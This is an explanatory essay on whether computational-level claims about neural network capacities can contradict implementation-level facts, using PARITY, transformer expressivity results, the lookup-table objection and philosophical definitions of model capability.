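# Consistency between computational-level and implementation-level explanations of neural network capacities

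## Levels of explanation and what it means to credit a network with a capacity

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output by doing arithmetic with a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers write the code for the arithmetic and for the training procedure that adjusts the weights, but they don't set the weights by hand. People specify how models learn but not what they learn, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) put it in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of such systems.

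A network can be described at two levels. An implementation-level description states how the network is realised: its architecture, weights, numerical precision, training procedure and starting weights. The network's builders have most of this on file. A computational-level description states what function the network computes, on which inputs, and why it computes that one. Somebody has to infer this, usually from the network's behaviour, and may get it wrong. The two descriptions can contradict each other, as when people credit a model with a function that no setting of its weights could compute.

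The worry dates back at least to 1969, when Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert studied which functions particular network architectures could and could not represent. Barez and colleagues note that these results contributed to a temporary decline in neural-network research.

### Marr's three levels

The idea of levels of explanation comes from the study of vision. In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr argued that completely understanding an information-processing machine requires explaining it at three levels, and he used a supermarket cash register as an example.

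At the computational level, the explanation covers what the register does and why. The register adds, taking a pair of numbers such as 3 and 4 to a single number, 7. It adds rather than multiplies because of how shopping should work. A customer who buys nothing should pay nothing, and one who returns an item for a refund should end up having paid nothing for it. Neither the order in which the goods reach the till nor splitting them into two piles should change the total. These four conditions almost define addition, and Marr calls it a theorem that they do, but a register that took the cube root of the sum of the cubed prices would also satisfy them. It would charge about 4.50 for two items priced at 3 and 4. Since a list of sensible properties can fit more than one function, there is good reason to write down the function itself.

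The algorithmic level describes how the register represents numbers and which steps it uses to add them. Registers usually work with decimal digits, starting from the rightmost digit and carrying when a sum exceeds 9. Roman numerals would need different steps. The implementation level describes the physical machinery, in this case wires and transistors. A child adding on paper may follow the same algorithm as the register with none of the same parts.

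Marr's computational level covers both what a system computes and why, though many readers leave out the "why". Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, insist on keeping it and locate it outside the machine. One of their examples is a network of brain cells that turns signals about the velocity of the eyes into signals about their position. The network computes an integral because the position of a moving eye is the integral of its velocity. If it computed an unrelated function, it would send the eyes to the wrong place. Marr thought the three levels were "coupled, but only loosely", and people still disagree about how loosely.

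He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) apply the scheme to language models, using an example from grammar. The computational-level claim is that a model can complete sentences grammatically. The algorithmic claim is that it finds the subject, works out whether the subject is singular or plural, and then does the same for the verb. The implementation-level claim specifies which neurons encode the subject's number.

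When a system learns, the levels can describe either the learning process or the finished system. Hamrick and Mohamed (2020), in *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning*, apply the levels to a system that learns to play Atari video games. They put the goal of maximising reward at the computational level, the learning rule at the algorithmic level, and the architecture, the optimiser and other engineering settings at the implementation level. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, object that this analyses the learning process and leaves open what the finished network does. A claim about a capacity concerns the finished network, but the architecture and the optimiser still belong to its implementation because they limit which networks training can produce.

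### Behaviour and capacity

In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) take from neuroscience a distinction often overlooked in casual discussion of AI abilities. A behaviour is something one can observe, namely that a particular input led to a particular output. A capacity is the underlying ability to turn certain inputs into certain outputs. It is fully defined by its domain (the set of inputs on which it holds) and the function from those inputs to outputs.

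In their example, a network sorts photographs, grouping cats and dogs together as animals and separating them from inanimate objects. The network may have built an abstract representation of animals, or it may only detect grass. If the animals in the training photographs mostly stood on grass and the objects mostly stood on tables, detecting grass would sort those photographs equally well. Researchers call this a shortcut. A network that represents animals and one that detects grass would behave identically on those photographs, but they have different capacities and would classify a photograph of a cat on a table differently.

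In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) report an experiment in which GPT-4 had to count the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time when the answer was 29, presumably because the number 30 appears more often in text. Someone who tested it only on lists of 30 letters would have concluded that it could count. A model may also have a capacity but fail to show it because of how a question is phrased, which is why cognitive scientists distinguish competence from performance.

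### Factual recall as a computational problem

The everyday version of factual recall is that a model "knows" things about the world: given the words "The capital of France is", it continues with "Paris". That is too vague to hold against a description of the network. Vilas and colleagues make it precise by writing a fact as a triple (S, R, A) of a subject, a relation and an attribute, for instance (France, capital, Paris). A fact domain D is a fixed, finite set of such triples, say those of political geography, and the symbol ⊥ marks a missing part. Factual recall on D is then this problem:

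*Input:* an incomplete triple (S, R, ⊥) that corresponds to some complete fact (S, R, A) in D.

*Output:* a completion of that triple that is itself in D.

So (France, capital, ⊥) maps to (France, capital, Paris). This definition is more specific than the word "knows". It covers only questions that D can answer, so a model that invents a capital for Atlantis can still have the capacity. The correct answer is whatever D lists, so if D listed Sydney as the capital of Australia, a model with the capacity would have to answer Sydney. Where several attributes fit, as with (France, city, ⊥), any of them counts as correct, and making the problem a single function would require a rule for choosing among them. A network receives words rather than triples, so somebody has to decide which wordings count as which triple. Vilas and colleagues point out that a model may miss a fact because it never encountered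 the fact in training or merely because the prompt was badly built. They offer the definition as a first version, for later refinement. For the "why", they point to the setting, since factual recall will tend to emerge in a chatbot whose users expect truthful information.

Vilas and colleagues put three levels below this computational level, where Marr had two. *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry* (Marr and Poggio, 1976) had listed four levels, but later writers dropped the one between the algorithm and the hardware. Vilas and colleagues bring it back, in altered form, as the level of primitive operations and representations, the building blocks that the algorithm uses.

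In factual recall, for example, a candidate algorithm uses the subject, France, to raise the scores of associated attributes such as Paris, Lyon and the euro. It uses the relation, "capital of", to raise the scores of Paris, Rome and Tokyo, and then raises scores again using the subject and relation together. Finally, it combines the scores and outputs the highest, Paris. The primitive is whatever raises the scores. Vilas and colleagues propose a key-value memory, in which a "key" detects a pattern in the input and its paired "value" outputs the associated information. At the implementation level, either of the two main kinds of component in a language model can serve as such a memory. Primitives of this sort may form during training, so they aren't necessarily the parts that engineers programmed in.

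### What an implementation consists of

Those programmed parts are much the same in most current language models, which are transformers. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually full implementation-level description of a small transformer with 1.61 billion weights.

A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers, 2,048 of them in OPEN-1B. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, 24 in OPEN-1B. Each layer begins with attention, which moves information between tokens. For each token, the network scores that token and the ones before it for relevance, converts the scores into shares that add up to one, and averages the information from those tokens according to their shares. If four tokens stand for the bits 1, 0, 1 and 1 and the shares are equal, the average is 3/4, the proportion of ones.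 OPEN-1B runs 16 of these operations, called heads, in parallel in every layer, and in most layers they can reach back only 512 tokens. A feed-forward step then transforms each token's list separately.

After the last layer, the program uses the list at the final position to compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary, then picks one token. This whole process, from input text to one output token, is called a forward pass. It uses the same 24 layers however long or hard the question is. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) defines a transformer as a function from a sequence of tokens to the most probable next token. This definition gives the machine the same form as a capacity, so the two can be compared.

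The arithmetic is approximate because computers store these numbers with limited precision and round after nearly every operation. As Donaghy and colleagues explain, this means (a + b) + c need not equal a + (b + c). OPEN-1B stores its weights in BF16, a 16-bit format, and does much of its multiplication on 8-bit integers. In BF16, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, so a network that kept a running count in that format by adding one at a time would never get past 256.

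Training starts from random weights. For OPEN-1B, the program drew them from a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 0.02, cut off at two standard deviations, so they all lay between −0.04 and 0.04. Gradient descent then adjusted them. In each step, the network runs forward passes on real text, and the program measures how badly it predicted the next tokens, works out which small change to each weight would reduce the error, and shifts all the weights accordingly. OPEN-1B went through 80,957 such steps on 400 billion tokens. Gradient descent moves downhill from its starting point and never surveys the whole space of possible weights, so the random start is as much a part of the implementation as the number of layers.

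A model in use runs many forward passes, adding each new token to the text before the next pass. It may use some of those tokens for intermediate working, called a chain of thought, before it answers, and this can change what the system is able to do. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, discuss the function PARITY, which transformers compute poorly on inputs longer than those in training but well when they can write out intermediate steps. Anyone who credits a model with a capacity therefore has to say whether the model must exercise it in a single pass or may use a chain of thought.

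### PARITY

PARITY takes a string of bits and outputs whether the number of ones is odd or even. Kozachinskiy and colleagues write odd as 1 and even as 0. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) does the reverse, but the choice makes no difference.

The string 1011 has three ones, so its parity is odd. Changing any one of its bits gives 0011, 1111, 1001 or 1010, all of which have even parity. Changing a single bit flips the parity of any string, so a procedure that ignores even one bit will be wrong half the time on random strings.

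A network could classify all sixteen four-bit strings correctly by computing PARITY or by following the rule "answer odd if there are exactly one or exactly three ones". These are the same function on four-bit strings. On five-bit strings they differ only at 11111, which has five ones, so a short test could easily miss the difference. There are more than a trillion forty-bit strings, too many for any test to cover. It is therefore not very informative to say that a network computes PARITY without naming the domain. The claim that it does so on strings of every length goes far beyond what its behaviour could show.

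The implementation offers another kind of evidence about a claim as large as that. Kövér and colleagues distinguish whether any setting of the weights computes the function from whether training can reach such a setting. For any network and any proposed capacity, both questions bear on whether the network, built and trained as it was, could compute the function that people credit it with.

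## When a description of the task and a description of the network contradict each other

Some functions cannot be computed at all, some would take any computer too long, and others cannot be computed by networks of a particular design. Vilas and colleagues warn that a researcher could unknowingly attribute to a transformer a function that its design cannot compute, and they call the result an inconsistency between the levels. They advise researchers to consider what the implementation can yield when choosing a description of the task, and to examine the network's architecture, optimisation strategy and initialisation procedure. They do not define "inconsistency", and each of these three parts can conflict with a claim in a different way.

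### Three grades of inconsistency

Let W be the set of all weight settings that an architecture allows, and for each w in W, let F(w) be the function that the network computes with those weights. Suppose someone claims that a network with weights w computes a function f on a domain D. The claim is true if F(w) and f give the same output for every input in D. Even when D is too large to test in full, facts about the implementation can count against the claim, some more strongly than others.

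Inconsistency with the architecture is the strongest grade. It means that no choice of weights w in W makes the network compute f on D. The claim is then false of every network with that architecture, regardless of training time or data quality, and we can know this without examining the weights.

Inconsistency with the training procedure is weaker than inconsistency with the architecture. Some setting of the weights w gives f on D, but training has a negligible probability of ending at one, say less than one in a trillion, over the random starting weights and the random order of the data. An engineer could still work out suitable weights by hand and install them, so the claim is possible for the architecture, though extremely improbable for a network trained this way.

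In the weakest grade, inconsistency with the initialisation, training reaches f, but only from rare starting weights. Suppose one random draw in a thousand leads there. A laboratory that trains a single network has a 0.1% chance of getting the capacity, but one that trains a thousand and keeps the best has a 63% chance that at least one has it. The objection therefore has little force against a network picked from a large batch. This grade differs from the one above in degree. A run that started at weights that compute f would usually stay near them, so some starting point nearly always works, and the grade depends on how often the random draw supplies one.

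Only a conflict with the architecture is a logical contradiction. The other two conflicts make a claim unlikely, but strong enough evidence from the network's behaviour could outweigh them.

A claim that a network computes f can also be false without any inconsistency, when the network could compute f but computes something else. BERT, an early language model, did well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. *Representation in large language models* (2025) recounts how researchers traced this partly to a shortcut. BERT tended to treat a conclusion as following whenever all its words appeared in the premise. By that rule, "the lawyer paid the doctor" follows from "the doctor paid the lawyer". BERT's architecture does not explain the mistake, and the way to find it is to test sentences on which the shortcut and the task give different answers.

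An explanation can also get the function right and the steps wrong. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes an explanation that matches a network's outputs from one that also matches its internal steps. If a network adds correctly by a method nobody expected, the claim that it adds is still true, and only the account of its algorithm needs correcting.

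Strictly, even one ordinary error falsifies a claim about every input in D, so people either include an error rate in the claim or attribute the error to the test conditions. The conditions are often responsible, and prompt wording isn't the only one that matters. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a language model that can't answer in the required format may still show the relevant ability in the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers. Such failures disappear when the tester rewords the question or reads off the answer differently, whereas a failure caused by the architecture persists under any rewording that doesn't put the answer in the prompt.

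### The impossibility argument

An argument against a capacity from the architecture runs as follows:

1. The system computes f on D.
2. Every network of this architecture computes only functions in a class C.
3. On D, f is not in C.
4. So the first premise is false, and the system does not compute f on D.

The first premise is the claim being tested. If the first and second premises were both true, f would be in C, which contradicts the third premise. At least one of the three must therefore be false, and if the second and third are well established, it must be the first.

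Suppose a network consists of a single unit that receives two bits, x and y, and outputs 1 if ax + by is greater than t, and 0 otherwise, where a and b are weights and t is a threshold. Someone claims that it computes PARITY on two-bit strings, which means answering 1 for 01 and 10 and 0 for 00 and 11. The unit answers 0 for 00 only if t is at least 0, and it answers 1 for 10 and 01 only if a and b are each greater than t. But then a + b is greater than 2t, which is at least t because t isn't negative, so the unit answers 1 for 11, where PARITY requires 0. The claim is therefore false for every choice of weights and threshold.

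The unit can compute fourteen of the sixteen functions from two bits to one bit, all except PARITY and its opposite. On PARITY, it can still get any three of the four inputs right, so a tester who happened to leave out the input 11 could record a perfect score.

With real models, each premise is easier to attack. Those who say a model has the capacity can reply that the first premise misstates their claim. They may have meant strings of up to 40 bits, or 99% accuracy, or an answer that the model reaches after a chain of thought. The argument then refutes a claim they didn't make. It avoids this problem only if f, D and the system stay the same throughout.

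The second premise usually comes from a theorem about an idealised transformer, and it fails if the idealisation leaves out something that the real one can use. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) studies transformers that receive extra filler symbols after the input, which give them room for more parallel work. If the network stores each number in a fixed number of bits, these transformers compute exactly the functions in a uniform version of AC0, the class of circuits of constant depth with AND, OR and NOT gates. If the number of bits grows with the logarithm of the input length, they compute exactly those in a uniform version of TC0, which adds gates that test whether enough of their inputs are on. PARITY is in TC0 but not in AC0, so these transformers can compute it at every input length under the second assumption about rounding but not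 under the first.

A real model stores each number in a fixed number of bits and has a maximum input length, so neither assumption describes it exactly. Svete and colleagues find that once a padded transformer has enough bits at each position to tell the positions apart, neither widening the network nor changing the type of attention lets it compute more functions. Running the same layers repeatedly does, as far as anyone knows, because it makes the network deeper. Whoever uses the second premise should therefore check precision and depth first.

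The third premise may rest on a conjecture, because only some separations between classes have been proved. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, describes the best-known conjecture, P ≠ NP, which states roughly that there are problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly but can't find quickly. Aaronson reports that essentially all complexity theorists work on the assumption that it is true, but it remains unproved, so an argument that relies on it has a conditional conclusion. The third premise can also fail when input length is limited, because a function that is outside C when its inputs can be of any length may be inside C under that limit.

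### The lookup-table objection

A table can represent any function on a finite domain. There are 1,048,576 strings of 20 bits, so a table with that many entries can hold the answers to any yes-or-no question about them, such as whether a string has odd parity. A plain feed-forward network can store this table using one internal unit per string. Each unit's weights are set so that it switches on only for its own string, and its weight to the output equals the right answer. For 20-bit strings, this takes about 23 million weights, far fewer than the 1.61 billion in OPEN-1B.

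According to this objection, a function and a type of network cannot contradict each other on a bounded domain, because a large enough network of that type could always memorise the answers. Every deployed model has a bounded domain, since it accepts a limited number of tokens. If the objection is right, theorems about inputs of unlimited length never strictly apply to a real machine.

The objection depends on the words "large enough", and tables grow very fast. With one bit per entry:

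| Length of string | Entries in the table | Storage needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 1,048,576 | 131 kilobytes |
| 50 bits | about 1.1 × 10^15 | 141 terabytes |
| 300 bits | about 2 × 10^90 | about 20 billion bits for every atom in the observable universe |

At 16 bits each, OPEN-1B's weights take up 3.2 gigabytes. The 20-bit table would use about one part in 25,000 of that space, while the 50-bit table would need about 44,000 times as much space as the weights take up. Training couldn't have filled in the 50-bit table either, because there are about 2,800 times as many 50-bit strings as there were tokens in the training data. At 300 bits, no physical object could hold the table. The objection therefore holds at 20 bits, but it fails at 50 bits for this model and at 300 bits for any physical system.

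If the network's size is limited, a contradiction can appear even on a bounded domain. OPEN-1B's weights contain about 25.8 billion bits, so they have at most 2^(25.8 billion) settings, and the network can compute at most that many functions. There are 2^(2^n) yes-or-no functions on strings of n bits, or about 2^(34.4 billion) when n is 35, so for nearly all functions on 35-bit strings, no setting of OPEN-1B's weights computes the function.

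We can't tell from the count which functions these are, and the functions people credit models with computing tend to be the exceptions. PARITY, for example, has a short description: you start with "even", read the bits in order, and switch the answer at every 1. The same instructions work for 20 bits or 300. A table for 300-bit strings doesn't fit, but this shows only that a network that computes PARITY on them must do it some other way. Ruling out every other way requires a proof that no network with the given numbers of layers and weights computes PARITY on strings of that length.

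*Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) describes a lookup table as a way of trading computation for memory, and notes that using one can feel like cheating. A person who has memorized the products of single digits is using a table of 100 entries. If the same person memorized the million products of three-digit numbers, they would never need to calculate those either. People mix recall and calculation, and a contributor to *Ruling out lookup tables*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, remarks that most programs do too. Another participant there suggests that the size of the domain matters more than the number of values tested, because a small table can't hold a function with a large domain.

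Philosophers have discussed the same consideration. John Searle imagined a person in a room who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without understanding the language. *Is It Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* replaces Searle's room with a simpler one and argues that even there the behaviour is too complex to produce without the right mental qualities. Even for addition, a rulebook that only lists answers can be too large to use. A person who added lists of twenty ten-digit numbers by looking up the totals would need a book with 10^200 entries, whereas the rules for carrying fit on a page. Anyone who gets the sums right is therefore not using the book of totals, even though the number of possible lists is finite.

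The other way to get a contradiction is to claim the capacity at every length. People who say that a model "can add" don't usually mention a limit, and they expect the claim to predict answers at lengths they haven't tried. But a result about all lengths doesn't by itself establish what happens at a given length. Aaronson compares a method that takes 1.00000001^n steps with one that takes n^10000. The first eventually grows faster, so it counts as inefficient, yet at n = 300 it takes about one step and the second takes more than 10^24,000. Aaronson defends such classifications on empirical grounds, since methods that count as efficient have usually turned out to be fast in practice. That is a reason to treat an impossibility result for all lengths as a serious warning about a real model, but the length at which the model must start to fail has to be calculated separately.

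### Why one network has to serve every length

A claim about inputs of every length leaves open whether the same network has to handle all of them. Theorists often let the network change with the input length N, so they study a family of networks, one for each length. They have a good reason, since telling N positions apart takes about log N bits, or 20 bits for a million tokens, and a network with a fixed number of bits at each position eventually has too few. If the networks in a family can be unrelated to one another, the results become absurd.

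Svete and colleagues illustrate this with an example about Turing machines, which are idealised computer programs. All possible programs can be put in a numbered list, and the task is to accept a string of N ones if program number N eventually stops. No algorithm can do this correctly for every N, because it would solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable in 1936. But each length has only one such string, so the correct answer at that length is a single yes or no. If one circuit always answers yes and another always answers no, using whichever is right at each length gives a family of circuits that is never wrong. This family exists mathematically, although nobody could find out which circuit to use at every length.

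The lookup-table objection has the same weakness when someone applies it to all lengths at once. It supplies a separate table for each length, such as 20 or 21 bits, but no procedure that produces them all.

A uniformity requirement excludes such families. In the version that Svete and colleagues mostly use, a single program must be able to write out the network for any length N, using working memory that grows only as the logarithm of N. A stricter version, which they call full uniformity, requires one fixed set of weights for all lengths. Full uniformity is closest to a deployed model, which uses the same weights for ten tokens as for ten thousand.

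Uniformity matters more for showing that a capacity is possible than for showing that it isn't. If no family of networks computes f, even when each input length can have its own network, then no single network does. But a proof that a suitable network exists for each length may not help someone who has only one network. For example, suppose one token matters and gets an attention score of 1, while all the others get 0. Under the usual formula for turning scores into shares, that token receives 23% of the attention among 10 tokens but only 0.3% among 1,000. Some constructions therefore sharpen the attention as the input gets longer, which a network with fixed settings can't do in the same way. According to Svete and colleagues, it is still unclear whether one fixed transformer with ordinary attention can match one that attends only to the highest-scoring tokens.

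### What it means for a model to have a capability

A network that computes f on all of D has the capacity in the strictest sense, but people who evaluate commercial models often use "capability" more loosely. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) defines it as a hidden property that explains and predicts success across tasks, where more is always better. Models can have this property to different degrees, so it does not correspond to a single function that the architecture might be unable to compute.

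*What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) treats whether a model can do something as a yes-or-no question and asks what makes the answer yes. It first rejects some simple answers. One correct output isn't enough. An imagined model called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks every token at random, has some chance of producing any text, including a correct proof or a good translation, but that doesn't make it a mathematician or a translator. Reliable success isn't enough either, because it may be a coincidence. If a user writes "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" and the model answers 57, it has given the correct sum without adding. Similarly, a model can pass a test by memorising the answers, and BERT relied on shortcuts, so its scores fell once researchers wrote examples on which those shortcuts gave the wrong answer.

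Under their own definition, a model can do a task if and only if, in some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds across questions when the best explanation of its output is that it was "trying" to do the task. The background conditions include the prompt, how a program splits the text into tokens, and the method of choosing output tokens. They use "trying" as shorthand and don't mean to imply that a model has intentions. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts the definition as its philosophical account of what evaluators measure.

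Harding and Sharadin propose a two-part behavioural test for whether a model was "trying". The output should change when the tester makes a relevant change to the question, such as replacing 23 with 24 in 23 + 34. It should stay the same after an irrelevant change, such as asking for "the sum of 23 and 34". A model that outputs 57 because the user told it to fails the first part, since it would still answer 57 after the number changed. A relevant change must change the correct answer, so replacing 23 + 34 with 24 + 33 doesn't count, because the sum is still 57. For PARITY, flipping one bit is a relevant change, but flipping two isn't, because the parity stays the same.

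Their evaluation procedure follows from this. The evaluator puts many questions to the model under several sets of background conditions, discards the outputs that fail the test for "trying", and checks how many of the rest are correct. The model counts as having the capacity if it succeeds reliably under any one set of conditions.

Harding and Sharadin's definition makes it harder to refute a capability claim with an impossibility argument. They identify a model with the function that turns a list of tokens into a score for each possible next token, and they count a prompt that elicits a chain of thought among the background conditions. A proof that no transformer computes f in a single forward pass therefore doesn't show that the model lacks the capability. The argument's second premise would have to cover the model under every set of background conditions that the definition allows.

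The main objection concerns models that never "try". Companies fine-tune models on human preferences so that they refuse to do things like write hate speech. Harding and Sharadin think that this usually leaves the capability in place and makes the model less likely to use it, which would explain why clever prompts can still elicit hate speech. But suppose the training worked so well that no prompt could get the model to try. It seems right to say that this model can't write hate speech. Yet it may still be true that it would succeed if it tried, in which case the definition implies that it can.

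Philosophers had already met this problem in human cases. In a well-known example from Keith Lehrer, a man is so averse to red sweets that he can't bring himself to take one. He would succeed if he tried, but he can't try, so it is odd to say that he is able to take one. Harding and Sharadin reply that their notion of trying is so thin that the troublesome conditional may have no definite truth value. If it does have one, they could borrow a repair from Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan (2016), *Agentive Modals*, which requires that some action be practically available to the agent and that trying to do it would bring about the result. Harding and Sharadin suggest that an action is available to a language model to the extent that the model is likely to produce text that carries it out. Mandelkern (2024), in *Ability vs. control*, concedes that the repaired analysis has no extra resources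 for things that aren't agents, so it still needs something like Harding and Sharadin's thin notion of trying before it can apply to a model.

The problem also arises without refusals, as with a network that answers "odd" to every string of bits. Changing the string never changes its answer, so it never "tries" to compute PARITY, and no case could prove the conditional false. If the definition is read as a plain if-then statement, this network would count as able to compute PARITY. Asking what the network would do if it did try doesn't help much, because Harding and Sharadin identify a model by its architecture and weights. These fix the scores it gives for any input, so a network that responded differently to the same inputs would be a different model.

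Harding and Sharadin advise caution when a model "tries" on only a narrow range of questions. A stricter rule would require the model to "try" on most of the domain under at least one set of background conditions. The network that always answers "odd" would then lack the capability, as would the model trained so perfectly to refuse that no prompt can make it comply. A model that refuses by default but complies when given the right prompt would still have the capability.

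## Whether a description of the task has to fit the machine

An impossibility argument can show that a network does not compute the function people attribute to it. Many cognitive scientists would say that such a fact about the machinery can't count against a computational-level description, which leaves the machinery out on purpose.

### The case for keeping the levels apart

Marr (1976), in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, called the levels "nearly independent" and gave the example of the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal down into waves of different frequencies. Someone with fast digital memory will compute it with one algorithm, and someone with a laser and photographic plates will use another. The hardware affects the choice of algorithm, but the transform stays the same. This suggests an argument:

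1. The problem that a system has to solve determines the computational-level description.
2. That problem is the same whatever hardware the system runs on.
3. So facts about the hardware can't show that the description is wrong.

In *Vision*, an imaginary critic asks Marr what happens if neural networks cannot easily implement the best theory of a process but can implement a "poor man's version" of it. Marr replies that this has probably already happened. People can judge an object's shape from its shading, and Berthold Horn had worked out equations for doing this. Computers could solve the equations in simple cases, but Marr suspected that they were too difficult for networks of brain cells and that people rely on cruder assumptions that are often false. Marr still thought Horn's work was worthwhile because it would help researchers find the cruder method.

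This reply supports Horn's equations as a theory of the task, but not the claim that the human visual system solves them. The first premise doesn't support that claim either, because the problem determines what a system ought to compute, and the system may compute something else. Marr's 1976 paper also compares the levels to thermodynamics, in which physicists describe heat without tracking every particle but still try to show that this description agrees with the one in terms of particles.

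Philosophers have a related argument from multiple realisability, the thesis that very different physical systems can have the same mental state or compute the same function:

1. Many kinds of machine can compute the same function.
2. So the details of any one machine are not part of what it is to compute that function.
3. So people who study the function can ignore the machine.

In *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, McGrath and Russin (2024) accept the second statement but deny that the third follows. In their example, people can play chess with coconuts in the sand, so no physical property makes something a pawn. But a spectator who didn't know the rules could still learn something from a normal set, in which the eight pieces in the front row look alike and also move alike. Someone studying a trained network is in the same position as the spectator. The first statement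 also doesn't imply that a given machine can compute the function. For example, a single threshold unit can't compute PARITY, although a laptop can.

McGrath and Russin trace the mistake to a well-known 1988 attack on neural networks. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that such networks could at best be "mere" implementations of symbolic theories of the mind, so psychologists could learn nothing from them. McGrath and Russin reply that "implementation" has a strict sense and a loose one. In the strict sense, someone specifies the whole function in advance and the machine must match it. Psychologists usually use the loose sense, since terms like "executive function" are vague enough that a machine can count as implementing them while doing something unexpected. This vagueness also explains why many capacity claims never seem to conflict with an architecture.

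The distinction between competence and performance gives the most persuasive of these arguments. "The mouse the cat the dog chased bit ran away" is a grammatical sentence, but most people lose track of it. Linguists usually blame memory and don't conclude that English speakers lack the rule for embedding one clause in another. As Bechtel and Shagrir report, some writers identify the computational level with this kind of idealised competence and leave actual performance to the lower levels. The argument goes:

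1. The procedure that a system follows is distinct from the memory and time it has for following it.
2. A claim about a capacity concerns the procedure.
3. Some failures occur only because memory or time runs out.
4. So those failures don't refute the claim.

People reason this way about computers when they call a laptop a universal computer, meaning that it can run any program. Strictly speaking this is false, since a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory holds about 128 billion bits and some programs need more, but nobody thinks this is a serious objection to the description.

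### The case for mutual constraints

Vilas and colleagues take the opposite view. Following David Danks (2013) and Bradley Love (2021), they hold that results at one level suggest what to look for at the others, and that changing one description means revising the rest. Neuroscientists had long known which brain circuits were involved in speech, but they understood what each circuit did only after theorists proposed a sequence of steps. Findings about the machinery can also correct a theory. Researchers had located factual information in the middle layers of a GPT model, so those layers seemed the obvious place to edit facts. Hase and colleagues (2024) found that a fact's location did not predict where an edit would work, which suggests that the layers played a different role in recall than researchers had assumed.

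An appendix to the paper by Vilas and colleagues discusses how separable the levels are. Computer science formally distinguishes a function from the algorithms that compute it, and descriptions of the implementation have their own vocabulary, such as layers and attention heads. So it is usually easy to tell which level a statement belongs to. But statements at different levels can contradict each other. For example, "this system computes PARITY" and "this system is a single threshold unit" can't both be true.

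Mechanists, who hold that explaining a capacity means showing how a system's parts produce it, have a further complaint. Some of them regard a computational-level description as a sketch for later research to fill in. Shagrir and Bechtel (2017), in *Marr's Computational Level and Delineating Phenomena*, give it the job of specifying the phenomenon that a mechanism has to explain. On either view, the complaint can be put like this:

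1. To explain a network's answers by saying that it computes f is to say that something in the network realises f and produces those answers.
2. If no setting of the weights computes f, nothing in the network realises f.
3. So the statement doesn't explain the answers, even if most of them agree with f.

A sketch with gaps may still be useful, because somebody may fill them. If the description conflicts with the architecture, nobody can.

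The conclusion is right about one kind of explanation, but f may still belong in another. Suppose a network can't add in general, but gets most short sums right because training rewarded correct sums. Addition helps explain how the network came to give those answers, even though the network doesn't compute it.

### What justifies calling a laptop universal

The laptop is a problem for the mechanists because it too fails to compute functions that people credit it with. Suppose it runs a program that adds two numbers digit by digit, as Marr's cash register does. It fails on numbers too long for its memory, so it doesn't compute addition for every pair of numbers. The idealisation is still justified, because the same program would add longer numbers if the laptop had more memory, and the program already determines what the answers would be.

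Now suppose the laptop looks up sums in a table that covers numbers of up to three digits. More memory would make room for more entries, but somebody would have to supply them, because nothing in the laptop determines what they should be. So it would be wrong to say that only a lack of memory keeps this laptop from adding any two numbers.

A neural network of fixed depth can resemble either laptop, depending on which resource it runs out of. For example, a network can decide whether a string has more ones than zeros by attending equally to every bit and checking whether the average exceeds one half. If 501 of 1,001 bits are ones, the average is about 0.5005, which rounds to 0.5 in BF16, so the network gets the answer wrong. The same weights would give the right answer at higher precision, so the network seems to have the right procedure but too little precision.

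Depth is different because a longer prompt puts more tokens into each layer but doesn't add layers. Suppose a network has 24 layers and works through a string one bit per layer. An engineer could add a 25th layer, but it would need its own weights, which the weights of the other layers don't determine. The extra layer is like a new entry in the table. A network that runs the same layer repeatedly is closer to the first laptop, because one more repetition needs no new weights.

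A model that uses a chain of thought resembles a laptop in this respect, because it reuses the same weights for every token and the text serves as memory. If the model has learned a procedure that keeps working as the text grows, a longer context lets that procedure run for more steps, and the competence argument applies to the model as it does to the laptop.

### Approximating a theory

In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) propose a middle position. They argue that a symbolic system, such as a grammar or a logic, can be the right computational-level account of the problem a network faces, while the network only approximates that system by other means. Language models learn from text that follows a grammar, and often from code and mathematics. About 67% of the sentences generated by the early language model GPT-2 had a syntactic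 structure found in none of its training sentences, and models' new sentences generally obey the rules of syntax. A grammar therefore helps explain what these models produce, whether or not anything inside them applies its rules.

They apply the same reasoning to people, who also depart from symbolic ideals, and suggest that memory limits may excuse some of neural networks' failures on long inputs. The laptop example provides a test. If memory limits caused these failures, adding memory should fix them without changing the weights.

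The middle position avoids the contradiction by weakening the claim. "The network approximates f" can be true even when the network cannot compute f, but it can also be almost uninformative. For example, a network that always answers "odd" is right about PARITY half the time. A testable claim of approximation has to specify the inputs on which the network should be close to f, how to measure closeness, and whether the network is closer to f than to some simpler function. The implementation then matters again because it limits how close the network can get.

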